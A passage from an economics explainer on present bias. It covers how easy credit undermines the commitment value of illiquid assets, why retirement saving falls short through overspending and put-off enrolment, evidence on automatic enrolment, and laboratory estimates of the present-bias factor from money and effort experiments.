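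Evidence from individual households supports the claim that easier credit raises spending, without showing that it does so by removing a commitment that households valued. Maxted, Laibson and Moll (2024), in *Present Bias Amplifies the Household Balance-Sheet Channels of Macroeconomic Policy*, cite studies showing that people spend more when card companies raise their limits, and their own model with present bias reproduces this. But an unbiased household that is short of cash would also spend more if it could borrow more.

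### Same retirement wealth, different bank balances

Angeletos and colleagues combined the two explanations in their 2001 simulations, which include both uncertain income and an illiquid asset. The simulated households are headed by high-school graduates, who start at age 20 and retire at 63. Liquid savings earn 3.75 percent a year after inflation and tax. Credit cards charge 11.75 percent, and households can borrow up to 30 percent of a year's income. The illiquid asset, which resembles a house, provides benefits worth 5 percent of its value each year, but selling it costs $10,000 plus 10 percent of the price.

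They simulated one population with exponential discounting and another with β at 0.7. To compare them fairly, they chose each population's δ so that median wealth between ages 50 and 59 was 3.2 times income, as in American survey data. The resulting δ was 0.944 for the exponential households and 0.957 for the present-biased ones. The two populations thus approached retirement with about the same total wealth but differed in other respects.

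| | Exponential | Present-biased | American data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have over a month's income in liquid assets | 73% | 40% | 43% |
| Borrow on credit cards | 19% | 51% | 70% of households with cards |
| Average card debt | $900 | $3,400 | Over $5,000 per household with a card |
| Change in consumption for a predictable 1% change in income | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.19% to 0.33% |
| Extra fall in consumption around retirement | 3% | 14.5% | 11.6% |
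| Liquid share of total assets | 51% | 41% | 10% |

The present-biased population is closer to the data in every row. Most of the rows follow from having little cash, though, so they are not independent tests. A household with an empty account has to borrow when its income falls and cut its spending when it retires, even if it has known its retirement date for decades. Spending may also fall at retirement because retired people have more time to cook and shop around, and because some retire when their health fails. Angeletos and colleagues left both effects out, although they cite studies that found them too small to explain the fall.

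The last row is the poorest match. Real households hold 90 percent of their assets in illiquid form, but present bias raises the simulated share only from 49 to 59 percent. Angeletos and colleagues suggest that real illiquid assets may be easier to sell than those in their model, or that real bank accounts may pay less than the model's 3.75 percent. Their model also understates how much cash holdings rise with age. In the data, the share of households with more than a month's income in liquid assets rises from 19 percent among people in their twenties to 71 percent among those over 70. In the simulated present-biased population, it rises only from 34 to 46 percent.

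The simulations use one-year periods, which can produce the erratic solutions that Laibson and Maxted found for sophisticated households. The naive version avoids this problem and gave nearly the same results, so the one-year period probably did not cause the main contrasts in the table.

### Low cash without low wealth

The simulations show that present bias is compatible with substantial wealth. They do not show that it makes households poorer overall, because Angeletos and colleagues set total wealth to be the same in both populations. A single discount factor cannot easily explain why a household has little cash but a valuable house. A household with a δ low enough to make it run down its cash will usually put little into a house or pension as well. With two parameters, a low β can explain the lack of cash and a δ near 1 can explain the house.

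In the simulations, the present-biased household gives a benefit one year away a weight of 0.67 (0.7 × 0.957), while the exponential household gives it 0.944. After the first year, the present-biased household's weights decline more slowly because its δ is higher (0.957 against 0.944). Both households give a benefit 26 years away a weight of about 0.22, and the present-biased household gives more weight to anything later. It is also more patient when comparing one future year with the next. An asset that pays off over decades is therefore attractive to it, as long as it can get the money into the asset before spending it.

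For this reason, present bias predicts low cash more firmly than low total wealth. The effect on total wealth depends on δ and on how well households can put money out of their reach. In Laibson's 1997 model, β had no long-run effect on capital when asset sales were delayed, but a β of 0.4 reduced capital by a fifth when credit was instant. A household with a pension and a house may therefore be strongly present-biased, while one with neither may simply have a low δ or a low income.

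### Getting around the lock

In Laibson's model and in the simulations, a sophisticated household values illiquid assets because its later selves cannot easily spend them. Maxted argues in the 2025 paper that this protection often fails, because a household with money locked in a pension can still overspend by running down its bank account or using a credit card. He compares the search for commitment to Whack-a-Mole, since a temptation blocked in one place comes up in another.

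The household from the previous section, which has 120 to last from January to March and a β of 0.5, illustrates his point. It spends 60 in January and wants to spend 30 in each of the next two months. Suppose it locks 30 away until March. The table shows what it does in February, when its present bias returns. The last column gives the constant monthly spending over February and March that would be equally good by its long-run preferences.

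| Arrangement | February | March | Equivalent steady spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 40 | 20 | 28.3 |
| Lock, no credit available | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lock, credit card at 2% a month | 39.6 | 20.2 | 28.3 |
| Lock, lender charging 25% a month | 36 | 22.5 | 28.5 |

If the household cannot borrow, the lock works perfectly. If it has a credit card, the household borrows 9.6 in February and repays the debt from the money released in March, so it ends up almost exactly where it would have been without the lock. Interest makes it borrow a little less, but paying that interest roughly cancels the effect.

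Maxted proves a more general result for households that decide continuously and never reach a borrowing limit. Given the same income and account balances, a present-biased household divides its money between liquid and illiquid assets exactly as an unbiased one does. Later selves will spend the money in either account, so β reduces the value of both equally and cancels out, as it did when Laibson's household divided its wealth. Laibson's household still gained from the illiquid asset because its next self would run out of cash and have to stop spending. Maxted's household never runs out of money to spend, so it overspends by the same proportion however much it holds in illiquid assets.

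In the three-month example, a very high interest rate helps a little, and at 100 percent a month the household would not borrow at all. Choukhmane pointed out this exception for models with separate periods.

### When credit runs out

Maxted's objection no longer holds once a household reaches a borrowing limit it cannot exceed. The household can then spend at most its income minus any interest it owes, so its earlier selves have a reason to move money out of the liquid account to leave later selves at that limit. Laibson's 1997 household does this every period. Maxted concludes that the limit on the liquid account provides the commitment, not the illiquid asset by itself.

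The disagreement is therefore largely about how often real households hit borrowing limits. A homeowner with several unused credit cards can undo a pension contribution by borrowing the same evening, but someone whom banks turn down and who would not go to a payday lender cannot. Personal rules can also act as limits. A family that never puts groceries on a card has to eat more cheaply when its bank account is empty, even if a lender would help. Maxted accepts that such rules could restore the demand for illiquid assets, but his formal results do not cover them.

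Bernasconi's *Retirement and commitments with present-biased preferences* uses a German survey and finds that present-biased people who know about their bias are more likely to hold illiquid assets. This fits the commitment explanation, but people who understand their own weaknesses may also understand investments better, and so choose houses and pensions for ordinary financial reasons.

### Illiquid assets for their return

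A naive household sees no need for commitment because it expects to save as planned. It may still buy a house or pay into a pension because these often earn more than a bank account. The 2001 simulations suggest that this motive is strong, since naive households made almost the same choices as sophisticated ones. So most of the illiquid wealth in those simulations probably came from the return on the house and from patience (a high δ), and little from a desire for self-control.

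In Maxted and colleagues' 2024 model, every household is a naive homeowner with an uncertain income, a credit card and a mortgage. These households first build up a cushion of cash and then use any further cash to pay off the mortgage early, because its interest rate is higher than what liquid savings earn. Once the money is in the house, they can get it back only by refinancing, which takes money and effort. If their income drops, they use up the cushion and then borrow on the card, even though they may own much of their home.

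Present bias makes such households much more responsive to extra cash. In the model, the average household spends 4 percent of a small windfall on everyday consumption within a quarter under exponential discounting, and 14 percent under present bias. Estimates from real households are around 15 to 25 percent for non-durable goods. When durable goods are included, present bias raises the model's figure from 13 to 30 percent. Models without present bias can also produce large responses, but Maxted and colleagues object that these models often have to assume unrealistically low interest rates on card debt or unrealistically high returns on illiquid assets.

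### The present-bias dilemma

If locking money away does not help, a present-biased household has little power to prevent overspending by penalising itself, even though it may lose a large share of its lifetime consumption by overspending. Maxted calls this the present-bias dilemma. Under his assumptions, a change in interest rates, income or withdrawal costs makes a present-biased household better off only if it would also make an unbiased one better off. For example, no unbiased household would choose a higher borrowing rate, so a present-biased household would not gain from one either. It would borrow less, but it would pay more interest on each dollar it still borrowed.

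This contradicts Laibson's conclusion about credit. In his 1997 model, households would pay to avoid having instant credit, whereas in Maxted's, cheaper credit helps present-biased households whenever it helps everyone else. The difference again comes from whether borrowing limits bind. Maxted's result also offers an explanation for why people buy so few commitment devices, which had puzzled Laibson and other economists. Earlier explanations stressed the value of flexibility in an emergency. Maxted adds that a device that blocks only one way of overspending may be worthless even to someone who is sure there will be no emergency.

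He suggests some remedies. One is to find limits that actually bind. Another is to teach naive households about their own bias, since sophisticated ones lose less when σ is above 1. Governments can also charge a penalty for early spending and return the proceeds to households as a group, which individuals cannot do. The penalty still discourages withdrawals, but households as a whole do not lose the money.

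*Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy for naive households whose needs vary unpredictably. The government requires them to pay into accounts with different penalties for withdrawals before retirement, and divides the penalty revenue equally among them. If everyone has the same β, a single account with a penalty of 1 − β comes close to the best possible system. With β at 0.7, the penalty would be 30 percent, so somebody who withdraws a dollar gets 70 cents to spend. This offsets the extra weight she puts on spending now, so she withdraws roughly when it makes sense under her long-run preferences. American retirement accounts typically charge a 10 percent penalty.

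But people differ in their present bias, and a penalty that restrains someone with a β of 0.7 will do much less to restrain someone with a β of 0.4. Beshears and colleagues find that when β varies, two accounts come close to the best system, one liquid and the other completely locked until retirement.

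## How does present bias reduce saving for retirement?

Present bias can reduce a worker's retirement savings in two ways. She may spend too much of her pay each year and have little left to save, or she may intend to save but keep putting off the paperwork for her pension plan. Overspending reduces saving more when the bias is stronger, but procrastination can reduce saving to nothing even when the bias is slight.

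### Spending too much each year

Laibson's 1996 paper estimated the harm from overspending, using β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 a year, σ = 3 and a 4 percent return. A household with these values saves 13.3 percent of its income but would commit its later selves to saving 24.6 percent if it could. Its spending gives little sign of this gap, because an economist who assumed it discounted exponentially would infer a δ of 0.977, which is fairly patient.

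Laibson then looked for policies that would raise saving to the higher rate. One is to make people choose each year's spending a year in advance, as with a bank account that requires notice for withdrawals, so that β cancels out. Another is to pay extra interest on savings and penalise households that spend more than a set share of their wealth. A larger penalty reduces the extra interest needed.

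| Penalty on excess spending | Extra interest needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 points |
| 10% | 1.5 points |
| 40% | None |

A 10 percent penalty reduces the value of an extra dollar of spending to 90 cents. This has the same effect as raising β from 0.6 to 0.67 (0.6/0.9), so a lower interest rate is enough to offset the remaining bias.

The middle row resembles American policy, which imposes a 10 percent penalty on early withdrawals. Laibson estimated that the tax advantages of a 401(k), the usual retirement account that American employers offer, were worth about 1.75 percentage points of interest a year to a typical saver. But he noted that these accounts limit contributions and do not penalise people for failing to make them.

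In his model, the household would give up 90 percent of one year's income, or about 4 percent of its lifetime wealth, to have the government impose such a scheme. It needs the government's help because private commitments are easy to undo. The amount it would give up rises to 1.57 years' income if β is 0.5 and falls to 0.27 years' income if β is 0.75.

Present bias also weakens the effect of interest rates. If the interest rate rises by one point, an unbiased household with σ = 3 increases the growth rate of its consumption by 0.33 points, but Laibson's household increases it by only 0.23. A higher return leads each later self to spend a larger share of its wealth, so more of each saved dollar gets the low weight βδ in the Euler equation. This offsets part of the incentive to save.

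### Putting off enrolment

Incentives of this kind help only workers who join a plan. Suppose joining takes 10 units of effort on the day a worker does it, and she loses 1 unit of future benefits for each day she delays. β is 0.5 and δ is 1. If she joins today, the effort counts as 10. If she waits until tomorrow, the effort and the lost benefits add up to 11, but both are in the future, so today they count as 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 and she prefers to wait.

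How long she delays depends on whether she foresees her own bias. A naive worker doesn't foresee it, so she expects to join tomorrow, but the next day she faces the same choice and puts it off again. After 100 days she has lost 100 units to avoid 10 units of effort, and she still has not joined. An unbiased worker sees that she would lose 10 units by joining today and 11 by joining tomorrow, so she joins at once.

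A sophisticated worker knows she will be tempted to wait again tomorrow, so she considers how long the delay would last. Waiting k days feels like 0.5 × (10 + k), which is less than the 10 of joining now only if k is below 10. She will therefore accept a delay of up to about ten days but join now if the wait would be longer.

More generally, if joining takes effort E and each day of delay costs L, a sophisticated worker accepts a delay of up to E(1 − β)/(βL) days. A naive worker never joins if β is below E/(E + L), which is 0.91 in this example.

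| β | Naive worker | Longest delay a sophisticated worker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Joins at once | None |
| 0.9 | Never joins | 1 day |
| 0.7 | Never joins | 4 days |
| 0.5 | Never joins | 10 days |

A β of 0.9 does little harm through overspending. By Maxted's formula, a fully naive household with σ = 2 loses only 0.3 percent of its consumption. But in the enrolment example, a naive worker with the same β never joins the plan. Whether the worker saves at all in that example depends on whether they know about their own present bias, which made little difference to everyday spending.

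Better pension terms do little to persuade the naive worker. If the daily loss from waiting doubles to 2, joining tomorrow feels like 6 and joining today feels like 10, so she still waits. The daily loss would have to reach 10 before she joined. But a bonus of 5 units for joining today only would bring that 10 down to 5, and she would join.

### Making saving the default

Employers can also remove the need for paperwork by enrolling new workers automatically and letting them opt out. Opting out takes effort too, so a worker who would have procrastinated about enrolling stays in the plan.

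In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that automatic enrolment greatly increased the share of employees who contribute to a retirement plan, and later studies confirmed this. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that among workers hired before automatic enrolment, about 25 percent were in the plan after one month, 55 percent after two months and 80 percent after 20 months. Participation was much higher among workers enrolled automatically, and reached 100 percent after about 34 months.

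The slow rise among the earlier workers suggests that many were delaying rather than refusing to save. But the naive worker in the example would never join, so something must eventually prompt real workers to act. In the example, a quiet afternoon would be enough if it cut the effort of the paperwork from 10 units to 5.

*Mobilizing Savings with Automatic Contributions*, by Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, links defaults to present bias more directly. In the experiment, they randomly assigned 967 employees of Afghanistan's main mobile phone operator a default contribution of either 0 or 5 percent of pay. The 5 percent default raised the share who saved by 40 percentage points, which the researchers attribute mainly to present bias. Separate measures of present bias also predicted which employees responded to the default.

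Choukhmane's model can explain much of the same behaviour without present bias. It assumes that changing a pension contribution costs a worker $250 in money or effort. Her employer adds 50 cents to each dollar she contributes, but she earns the right to keep this match only gradually over two years. A new worker who may soon leave her job therefore has little reason to join the plan. If her employer has already enrolled her, the $250 cost gives her little reason to opt out. Workers outside the plan eventually join as they become entitled to more of the match. But $250 is a lot for filling in a form, so the figure may partly reflect procrastination.

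*Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-In and Auto-Enrollment?*, which links survey answers to pension records, finds that different characteristics predict who follows the default under opt-in and under auto-enrollment. If procrastination were the only cause, the same people would follow the default under both systems, so how much people want to save probably matters as well.

### Smaller effects over a working life

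Early studies mostly followed workers who stayed with one employer. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, also accounted for job changes and withdrawals. They studied nine American firms that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011, comparing 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced each employee's savings, including the employer's match and after withdrawals.

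Automatic enrolment on its own raised this rate by only 0.6 percent of income. Automatic escalation, which increases contributions each year unless the worker opts out, added 0.2 percent at firms that already had automatic enrolment. Introducing both together raised the rate by 0.8 percent. The average effect across all nine firms was 0.6 percent. Choi and colleagues would have predicted 2.6 percent, based on first-year contributions and the high acceptance of escalation in earlier research.

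Workers without automatic enrolment catch up with those who have it. In a sample of 46 plans, Choukhmane found that, among workers who stayed with their employer, automatic enrolment no longer increased total contributions after the first year. Workers also opt out of automatic increases in their contributions more often than researchers had expected. In 21 plans where these increases were the default, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, and 29 percent accepted the third.

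Changing jobs reduces the effect further. At the nine firms, between 43 and 90 percent of new employees left within five years, some before they were entitled to the full employer match. Departing employees cashed out 42 percent of their balances. Employers could close accounts worth less than $1,000 and send the worker a cheque, so some cash-outs were not the worker's choice.

Nine firms are a small sample, but Alight, a large pension administrator, reports that 40 percent of departing workers cash out their entire balance. Borrowing also offsets some of the money that stays in pension accounts. In research that Choi and colleagues cite, extra unsecured debt offset about 20 percent of the pension savings that automatic enrolment created.

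These findings suggest that automatic enrolment mostly brings saving forward by a year or two. Few workers seem to procrastinate for their whole careers, as the naive worker in the example would. But the withdrawals and borrowing are what one would expect from people who overspend whenever they can get at their money.

### Saved by default and spent after leaving

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Present Bias Causes and Then Dissipates Auto-Enrollment Savings Effects*, show how present bias could lead people first to keep savings and then to spend them. In their model, a naive worker holds ten jobs of five years each. Changing her contribution rate takes very little effort. When she leaves a job, her pension moves to an individual account that she can draw on before retirement if she pays a 10 percent penalty.

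In the model, an unbiased worker saves the same amount with or without automatic enrolment, because enrolling takes too little effort to affect her decision. By retirement, she has savings worth 14 years' pay, which is a lot because the model assumes retirement never ends. A present-biased worker keeps putting off enrolment and retires with nothing. If her employer enrols her at 3 percent of pay, she puts off changing that too, so her savings grow until she leaves the job and can withdraw them.

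Early in her career, she lives on 97 percent of her pay. Withdrawing a dollar gives her 90 cents to spend, which under log utility is worth 0.9/0.97. She wrongly expects to become a good saver, with enough wealth to consume 81 percent of her pay every year from then on, so a dollar left in the account is worth β/0.81 to her. She withdraws the dollar if 0.9/0.97 is larger than β/0.81, which means β is below 0.75.

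With β at 0.65, she empties the account after each of her first five jobs and spends part of it after the sixth. She then keeps more of her savings, because she has less than she expected and retirement is closer. If β is below 0.58, she spends everything she saved in her first nine jobs and retires with only the savings from her last job, which are less than a quarter of a year's pay.

This explanation depends on naivety, meaning that workers underestimate how present-biased they will be in the future. Beshears and colleagues report that automatic enrolment would have little effect at any stage on a fully sophisticated worker, who predicts that bias correctly. In their model, the government could solve the problem by locking the accounts until retirement and then paying the money out as a lifelong income. But some people who cash out after leaving a job need the money for rent or medical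 bills.

### A small reward and a large match

If procrastination keeps people out of pension plans, a small immediate reward should persuade more of them to join than a large delayed one. Bhargava and Conell-Price (2021), in *Serenity Now, Save Later?*, tested this with 1,137 low-saving employees at a large American firm. The firm matched contributions dollar for dollar up to 4 percent of salary, which was worth at least $2,000 a year to anyone who contributed 4 percent or more.

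Some employees were offered a $10 gift card for visiting the enrolment website and thinking about their contributions, whether or not they then saved more. Between 8 and 16 percent of employees increased their contributions in response, and the effect lasted for the months that followed. Those who had been saving too little to get the full employer match gained an average of $2,632 in matching contributions over the next calendar year. Explaining the match had no measurable effect, even on employees who had underestimated it. Employees whose survey answers suggested a strong focus on the present were at least twice as likely as others to respond to the gift card.

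The pattern matches the enrolment example, but the length of the delays is hard to explain. A match of $2,000 a year is worth about $5.50 a day. By the formula above, a sophisticated worker with β = 0.5 would wait three months only if joining cost her the equivalent of nearly $500. A naive worker could wait that long even if joining cost much less, but she would always expect to join the next day. Most of the employees said they intended to wait several weeks or months before saving more, so they do not fit the naive model either.

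Bhargava and Conell-Price add that if the effort of joining really cost hundreds of dollars, a $10 card would persuade only people for whom that cost exceeded the benefit by no more than $10. Few people are likely to be in that position.

Some employees who responded to the gift card were not overcoming impatience. An estimated 20 to 37 percent of employees outside the plan wrongly believed they were in it, and some of them probably discovered their mistake when the gift card prompted them to visit the website.

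### When workers choose their retirement date

So far, every worker has retired on a fixed date. If workers can choose the date, present bias may affect when they retire as well as how much they save. Peter Diamond and Botond Kőszegi added this choice in a 2003 model with three periods and sophisticated workers.

Present bias can lead a sophisticated worker, who foresees her own bias, to save less so that she won't retire early. In a small example, she has 100 this year. Next year she can retire or earn 20 by working, which takes effort worth 0.65 units of utility. In the third year she is retired. β is 0.5, utility is logarithmic, and she earns no interest. If she could commit to working next year, she would save 40 now. But with 40 saved, she would choose to retire next year, because the effort of working would be immediate and part of the benefit would come later. She therefore saves just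 under 37, little enough that she will choose to work.

Findley and Caliendo (2014), in *Time Inconsistency and Retirement Choice*, model a naive worker who starts work at 25, lives to 80 and discounts the future hyperbolically. She expects to save well, so she plans to retire at 61. To afford that, she borrows less and starts saving earlier than she otherwise would. She still saves less than she planned and keeps postponing retirement until she is 66.

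Findley and Caliendo compare the naive worker with an exponential worker who retires at 66, as planned. The naive worker's largest debt is only 46 percent of the exponential worker's. She begins to save 2.7 years earlier, and her savings at retirement are 97 percent as large. If both have to retire at 66, the naive worker borrows more and starts saving later, as usually predicted. The result is similar when Findley and Caliendo adjust the model so that both workers retire at 63, 69 or 72.

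The naive worker's self-control problem therefore leads her to work nearly five extra years rather than retire on a small pension. But if illness or redundancy forces her to stop at 61, she cannot make up the shortfall by working longer. Findley and Caliendo also question whether governments should help people reach their original saving goals, because these goals may assume an unrealistically early retirement.

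### Do present-biased people have smaller balances?

Goda, Levy and colleagues looked for a direct link between present bias and retirement savings in *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias* (2018; published in *Economic Inquiry* in 2019). Their analysis covers 2,315 people from two nationally representative American panels, who each answered two online surveys several weeks apart.

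One set of questions offered $100 today or a larger sum in 12 months, and the other offered $120 in 12 months or a larger sum in 24 months. The larger sum changed after each answer to narrow down the amount that made the person indifferent between the two options. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 today and $170 in a year, and between $120 in a year and $170 in two years. Her yearly discount factor, δ, is 120/170, or 0.71, and her present-bias factor, β, is 100/(0.71 × 170), or 0.83.

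The average β was 1.02, so the group showed no present bias on average, although 57 percent of respondents had a β below 1. People who were one standard deviation (0.21) more present-biased had about $19,000, or 10 percent, less in retirement savings at age 65. This estimate controls for income, education, financial literacy, cognitive ability and attitudes to risk. More present-biased people also made smaller regular contributions and held more of their wealth in housing, as Laibson's theory of illiquid assets predicts.

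Many people also underestimate how quickly savings grow with compound interest. A one-standard-deviation increase in this error was associated with $20,000 less in savings, about the same difference as for present bias. Goda and colleagues calculate that eliminating both biases would raise retirement savings by about 12 percent, far less than the near-doubling of the saving rate in Laibson's calibration.

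The survey shows a correlation, and low savings may cause some of the measured present bias, since people without savings may need the $100 today. Errors in measuring β, however, could make the link look weaker than it is. The answers are also not literal measures of how people discount utility. The average δ was 0.70 a year, which would give a benefit 30 years away a weight of about 0.00002, and hardly anyone that impatient would save for retirement.

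## What do laboratory experiments measure?

Goda and colleagues measured β by asking people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Most researchers have used similar questions, but many economists now doubt that choices about money show how people discount utility. In newer experiments, participants decide when to do unpleasant work, and they usually show stronger present bias than people choosing between payments.

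### Money sooner or money later

In the simplest design, experimenters estimate β by comparing a person's choices between money today and money later with her choices between money on two future dates, as in Goda and colleagues' survey. They often give her a list of choices, such as $50 in a month against $36, $38, $40 or $42 today, and record the amount at which she switches to taking the money today.

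The design is popular because it is simple. In a 2014 search, Cohen and colleagues found 222 publications that measured time preferences, and more than 60 percent of them used choices between earlier and later payments.

The calculation assumes that utility rises in proportion to money. On that assumption, the person in the earlier example who found $170 in a year as good as $100 today had a β of 0.83 and a yearly δ of 0.71. But if her utility is the square root of the money she gets (σ = 0.5), $170 is worth only 1.3 times as much to her as $100, and the same answers imply a β of 0.91 and a δ of 0.84.

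### Dividing a sum between two dates

In 2012 James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced the convex time budget, a design that lets experimenters estimate curvature (σ) together with β and δ. The participant divides a sum between two dates, and every dollar she gives up on the sooner date adds r dollars on the later one. She might choose $20 later, $20/r sooner, or any mix in between. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, set out the mathematics. Leaving aside any other money she has to spend, her best mix satisfies

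later payment ÷ sooner payment = (r × β × δᵏ)^(1/σ),

where k is the number of days between the payments. If both dates are in the future, β applies to both and drops out. The table shows three choices by an invented participant, with three weeks between the payments each time.

| Dates | r | Sooner | Later | Later ÷ sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 weeks and in 6 weeks | 1 | $10.20 | $9.80 | 0.96 |
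| In 3 weeks and in 6 weeks | 1.25 | $7.27 | $10.91 | 1.50 |
| Today and in 3 weeks | 1.25 | $8.11 | $9.86 | 1.22 |

Only r changes between the first two rows. It rises by a factor of 1.25, and the ratio of the payments rises by a factor of 1.56, which is 1.25 squared, so 1/σ is 2 and σ is 0.5. In the first row r is 1 and β plays no part, so the ratio of 0.96 is the square of δᵏ, which makes δᵏ 0.98 over three weeks. In the third row the sooner date moves to today, and the ratio falls to 0.81 times its value in the second row, so β is the square root of 0.81, or 0.9.

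Real answers are less tidy, so researchers ask about 20 such questions and estimate the three values by regression.

### What a money choice reveals

These calculations assume that people get the utility from a payment on the day it arrives, but people rarely spend money as soon as they receive it. Cohen and colleagues point out that only someone who was completely unable to borrow, or who never looked ahead, would spend every payment on arrival.

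Suppose a student can have $100 today or $110 in a month, and has a credit card that charges 2 percent a month. She should choose the $110 even if her β is 0.5. If she wants to spend $100 tonight, she can borrow it, repay $102 out of the $110 and keep $8. Her choice shows that she can borrow for less than 10 percent a month, but it doesn't show how she discounts utility.

Real participants don't seem to reason this way. When the economists Coller and Williams explained the borrowing argument to participants in 1999 and told them the market interest rates, the participants' choices changed only slightly. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that many participants don't pick the option that would make them richest, and say that what those participants are doing instead is an open question. Choices about money therefore reflect more than interest rates, but economists can't say how much of the rest is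 discounting.

Participants may also prefer money today because they doubt that the experimenter will pay later, or because collecting a second payment is a nuisance. Doubt alone can produce choices that look like present bias. In another experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger, participants preferred the sooner payment when it was certain and the later one had an 80 percent chance of arriving. When the sooner payment had a 50 percent chance of arriving and the later one 40 percent, they chose more patiently. Under the standard theory of risk, they should have made the same choice in both situations, because the later payment was four fifths as likely to arrive as the sooner one in each.

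To build trust, Andreoni and Sprenger gave participants a researcher's business card and told them to get in touch if a payment didn't arrive. They also split the participation fee between the two dates, so everyone had two payments to collect whatever they chose. With controls like these, several teams found almost no present bias for money on average.

But the controls may also have hidden some present bias. Andreoni and Sprenger put "today's" money in participants' mailboxes by 5 p.m. If "now" lasts only an hour or two, a payment at 5 p.m. is in the future, and β cancels out as it does in the first two rows of the table. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2017) tested this in *How Soon Is Now?* by varying when participants received the "immediate" payment, and they report evidence of present bias in convex budgets.

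The pooled data support the argument, though the effect is small. Across the money experiments that Imai and colleagues collected, β was 0.03 to 0.05 lower when participants got the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than when they got it later that day.

Results may also depend on who participates. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, studied 697 high-school students from low-income families in China. When the students decided on the sooner date, they took 7 percent more money and 4.2 percent more food on that date than when they decided in advance. Cheung and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found no bias for money because their better-off participants had few self-control problems. Alternatively, a teenager with no savings and no credit card may spend money soon after getting it, so that a payment is closer to consumption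 for her than for a student at a rich university.

### Choosing when to work

Asking participants to choose when to work, rather than when to receive money, avoids most of these problems, because they cannot borrow finished work from a bank. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger took this approach in *Working Over Time* (2013), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2015. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week experiment. Participants transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and played short games of Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. Everyone who finished received $100 in the last week, so their choices affected when they worked but not when they were paid.

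In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks. Each task they took on in the second week spared them between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in the third, depending on the question. In the second week they answered the same questions again, when the earlier work was due that day. A computer then picked one answer at random from the two sets, and participants had to do the work that answer specified.

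Researchers estimate β as they do with money, except that participants spread out unpleasant work. In the first week β cancels out, because all the work lies in the future. In the second week today's tasks count in full and next week's are weighted by β, so a present-biased participant postpones some of today's work. Researchers vary the exchange rate between tasks to estimate how quickly extra work becomes more tiresome.

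On average, participants planned to do 26.6 tasks on the sooner date but cut this to 24.1 when the day came, a fall of 9 percent. Augenblick and colleagues estimate β at 0.89 for these effort choices and at 0.97 when the same people divided money between dates. Participants received the "immediate" money in cash in the laboratory, so delayed payment cannot explain why the bias was so small.

Fifty-six percent of participants were present-biased by the effort measure and 33 percent by the money measure, and the correlation between a person's two values of β was about zero. If people have a general tendency to favour the present, at least one of the measures must therefore be a poor guide to it. Among the Chinese students, however, bias for money was moderately correlated with bias for food, and choices about money predicted drinking, smoking and school results better than choices about food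 did.

Augenblick and colleagues have some evidence that the effort measure picks up present bias and not just changes of mind. In the fourth week they let participants choose whether the computer would favour their early decisions or their later ones. Favouring the early decisions is a form of commitment, and 59 percent chose it when it was free. In the first round, these participants had cut the work due sooner by 3.6 tasks when the day came, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Participants who had merely misjudged how tired they would be would have no reason to commit. But hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents to do so, so either they did not care much about commitment or most of them did not foresee how much work they would put off.

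Two features of the experiment may have made the bias look too small. People who sign up for seven weeks of dull work and a payment at the end are probably more patient than average. Also, the computer picked one answer from many, so each choice made on the day had only a 9 percent chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect.

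Later effort experiments have generally found somewhat lower values of β. Augenblick and Matthew Rabin estimated β at about 0.83 in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Their participants chose how much to work at different wages and predicted what they would choose on a later date, so the gap between prediction and choice shows how well people foresee their own bias. Cerrone et al. object that the calculation assumes people have the same present bias, and the same awareness of it, for effort and for money. The 2015 results give good reason to doubt this assumption.

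### Pooling the estimates

In a 2021 *Economic Journal* article, Imai and colleagues analyzed 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. About 77 percent of the estimates were below 1. Their averages, shown in the table, exclude three outliers, all from money experiments.

| | Money | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 193 | 24 |
| Average, with more weight on precise estimates | 0.99 | 0.91 |
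| Average, allowing the true β to differ between studies | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Corrected by extrapolating to a perfectly precise study | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Corrected by modelling which results get reported | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Corrected by relying on the most precise studies | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The last three rows correct for selective reporting, which happens when researchers or journals hold back results that do not show the expected bias. An imprecise study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is far from 1. So if insignificant results tend to go unpublished, the imprecise studies that are published will have unusually low values of β. Imai and colleagues found this pattern, more strongly for effort than for money, and called the selective reporting modest.

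The first correction fits a line through the estimates and extends it to an error of zero. For effort, this gives 0.99, which would mean almost no present bias, but the result is based on only 24 estimates from nine studies. Imai and colleagues got 0.93 when they assumed that the distortion grows with the square of a study's error. They settle on a range of 0.90 to 0.93, which is reasonable, though the data do not rule out a smaller bias.

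Laboratory participants also showed more present bias for money than participants in field experiments. β was 0.07 to 0.09 higher in the field, with other features of the studies held constant. This is a reason to be cautious about applying laboratory values to households, although field experiments also tend to recruit different kinds of people.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, find more present bias in a larger set of 86 studies that is not limited to convex budgets. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimate β at 0.94 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). For everything else, such as food and effort, they estimate 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86) and find no sign of selective reporting. The bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for other rewards such as real consumption.

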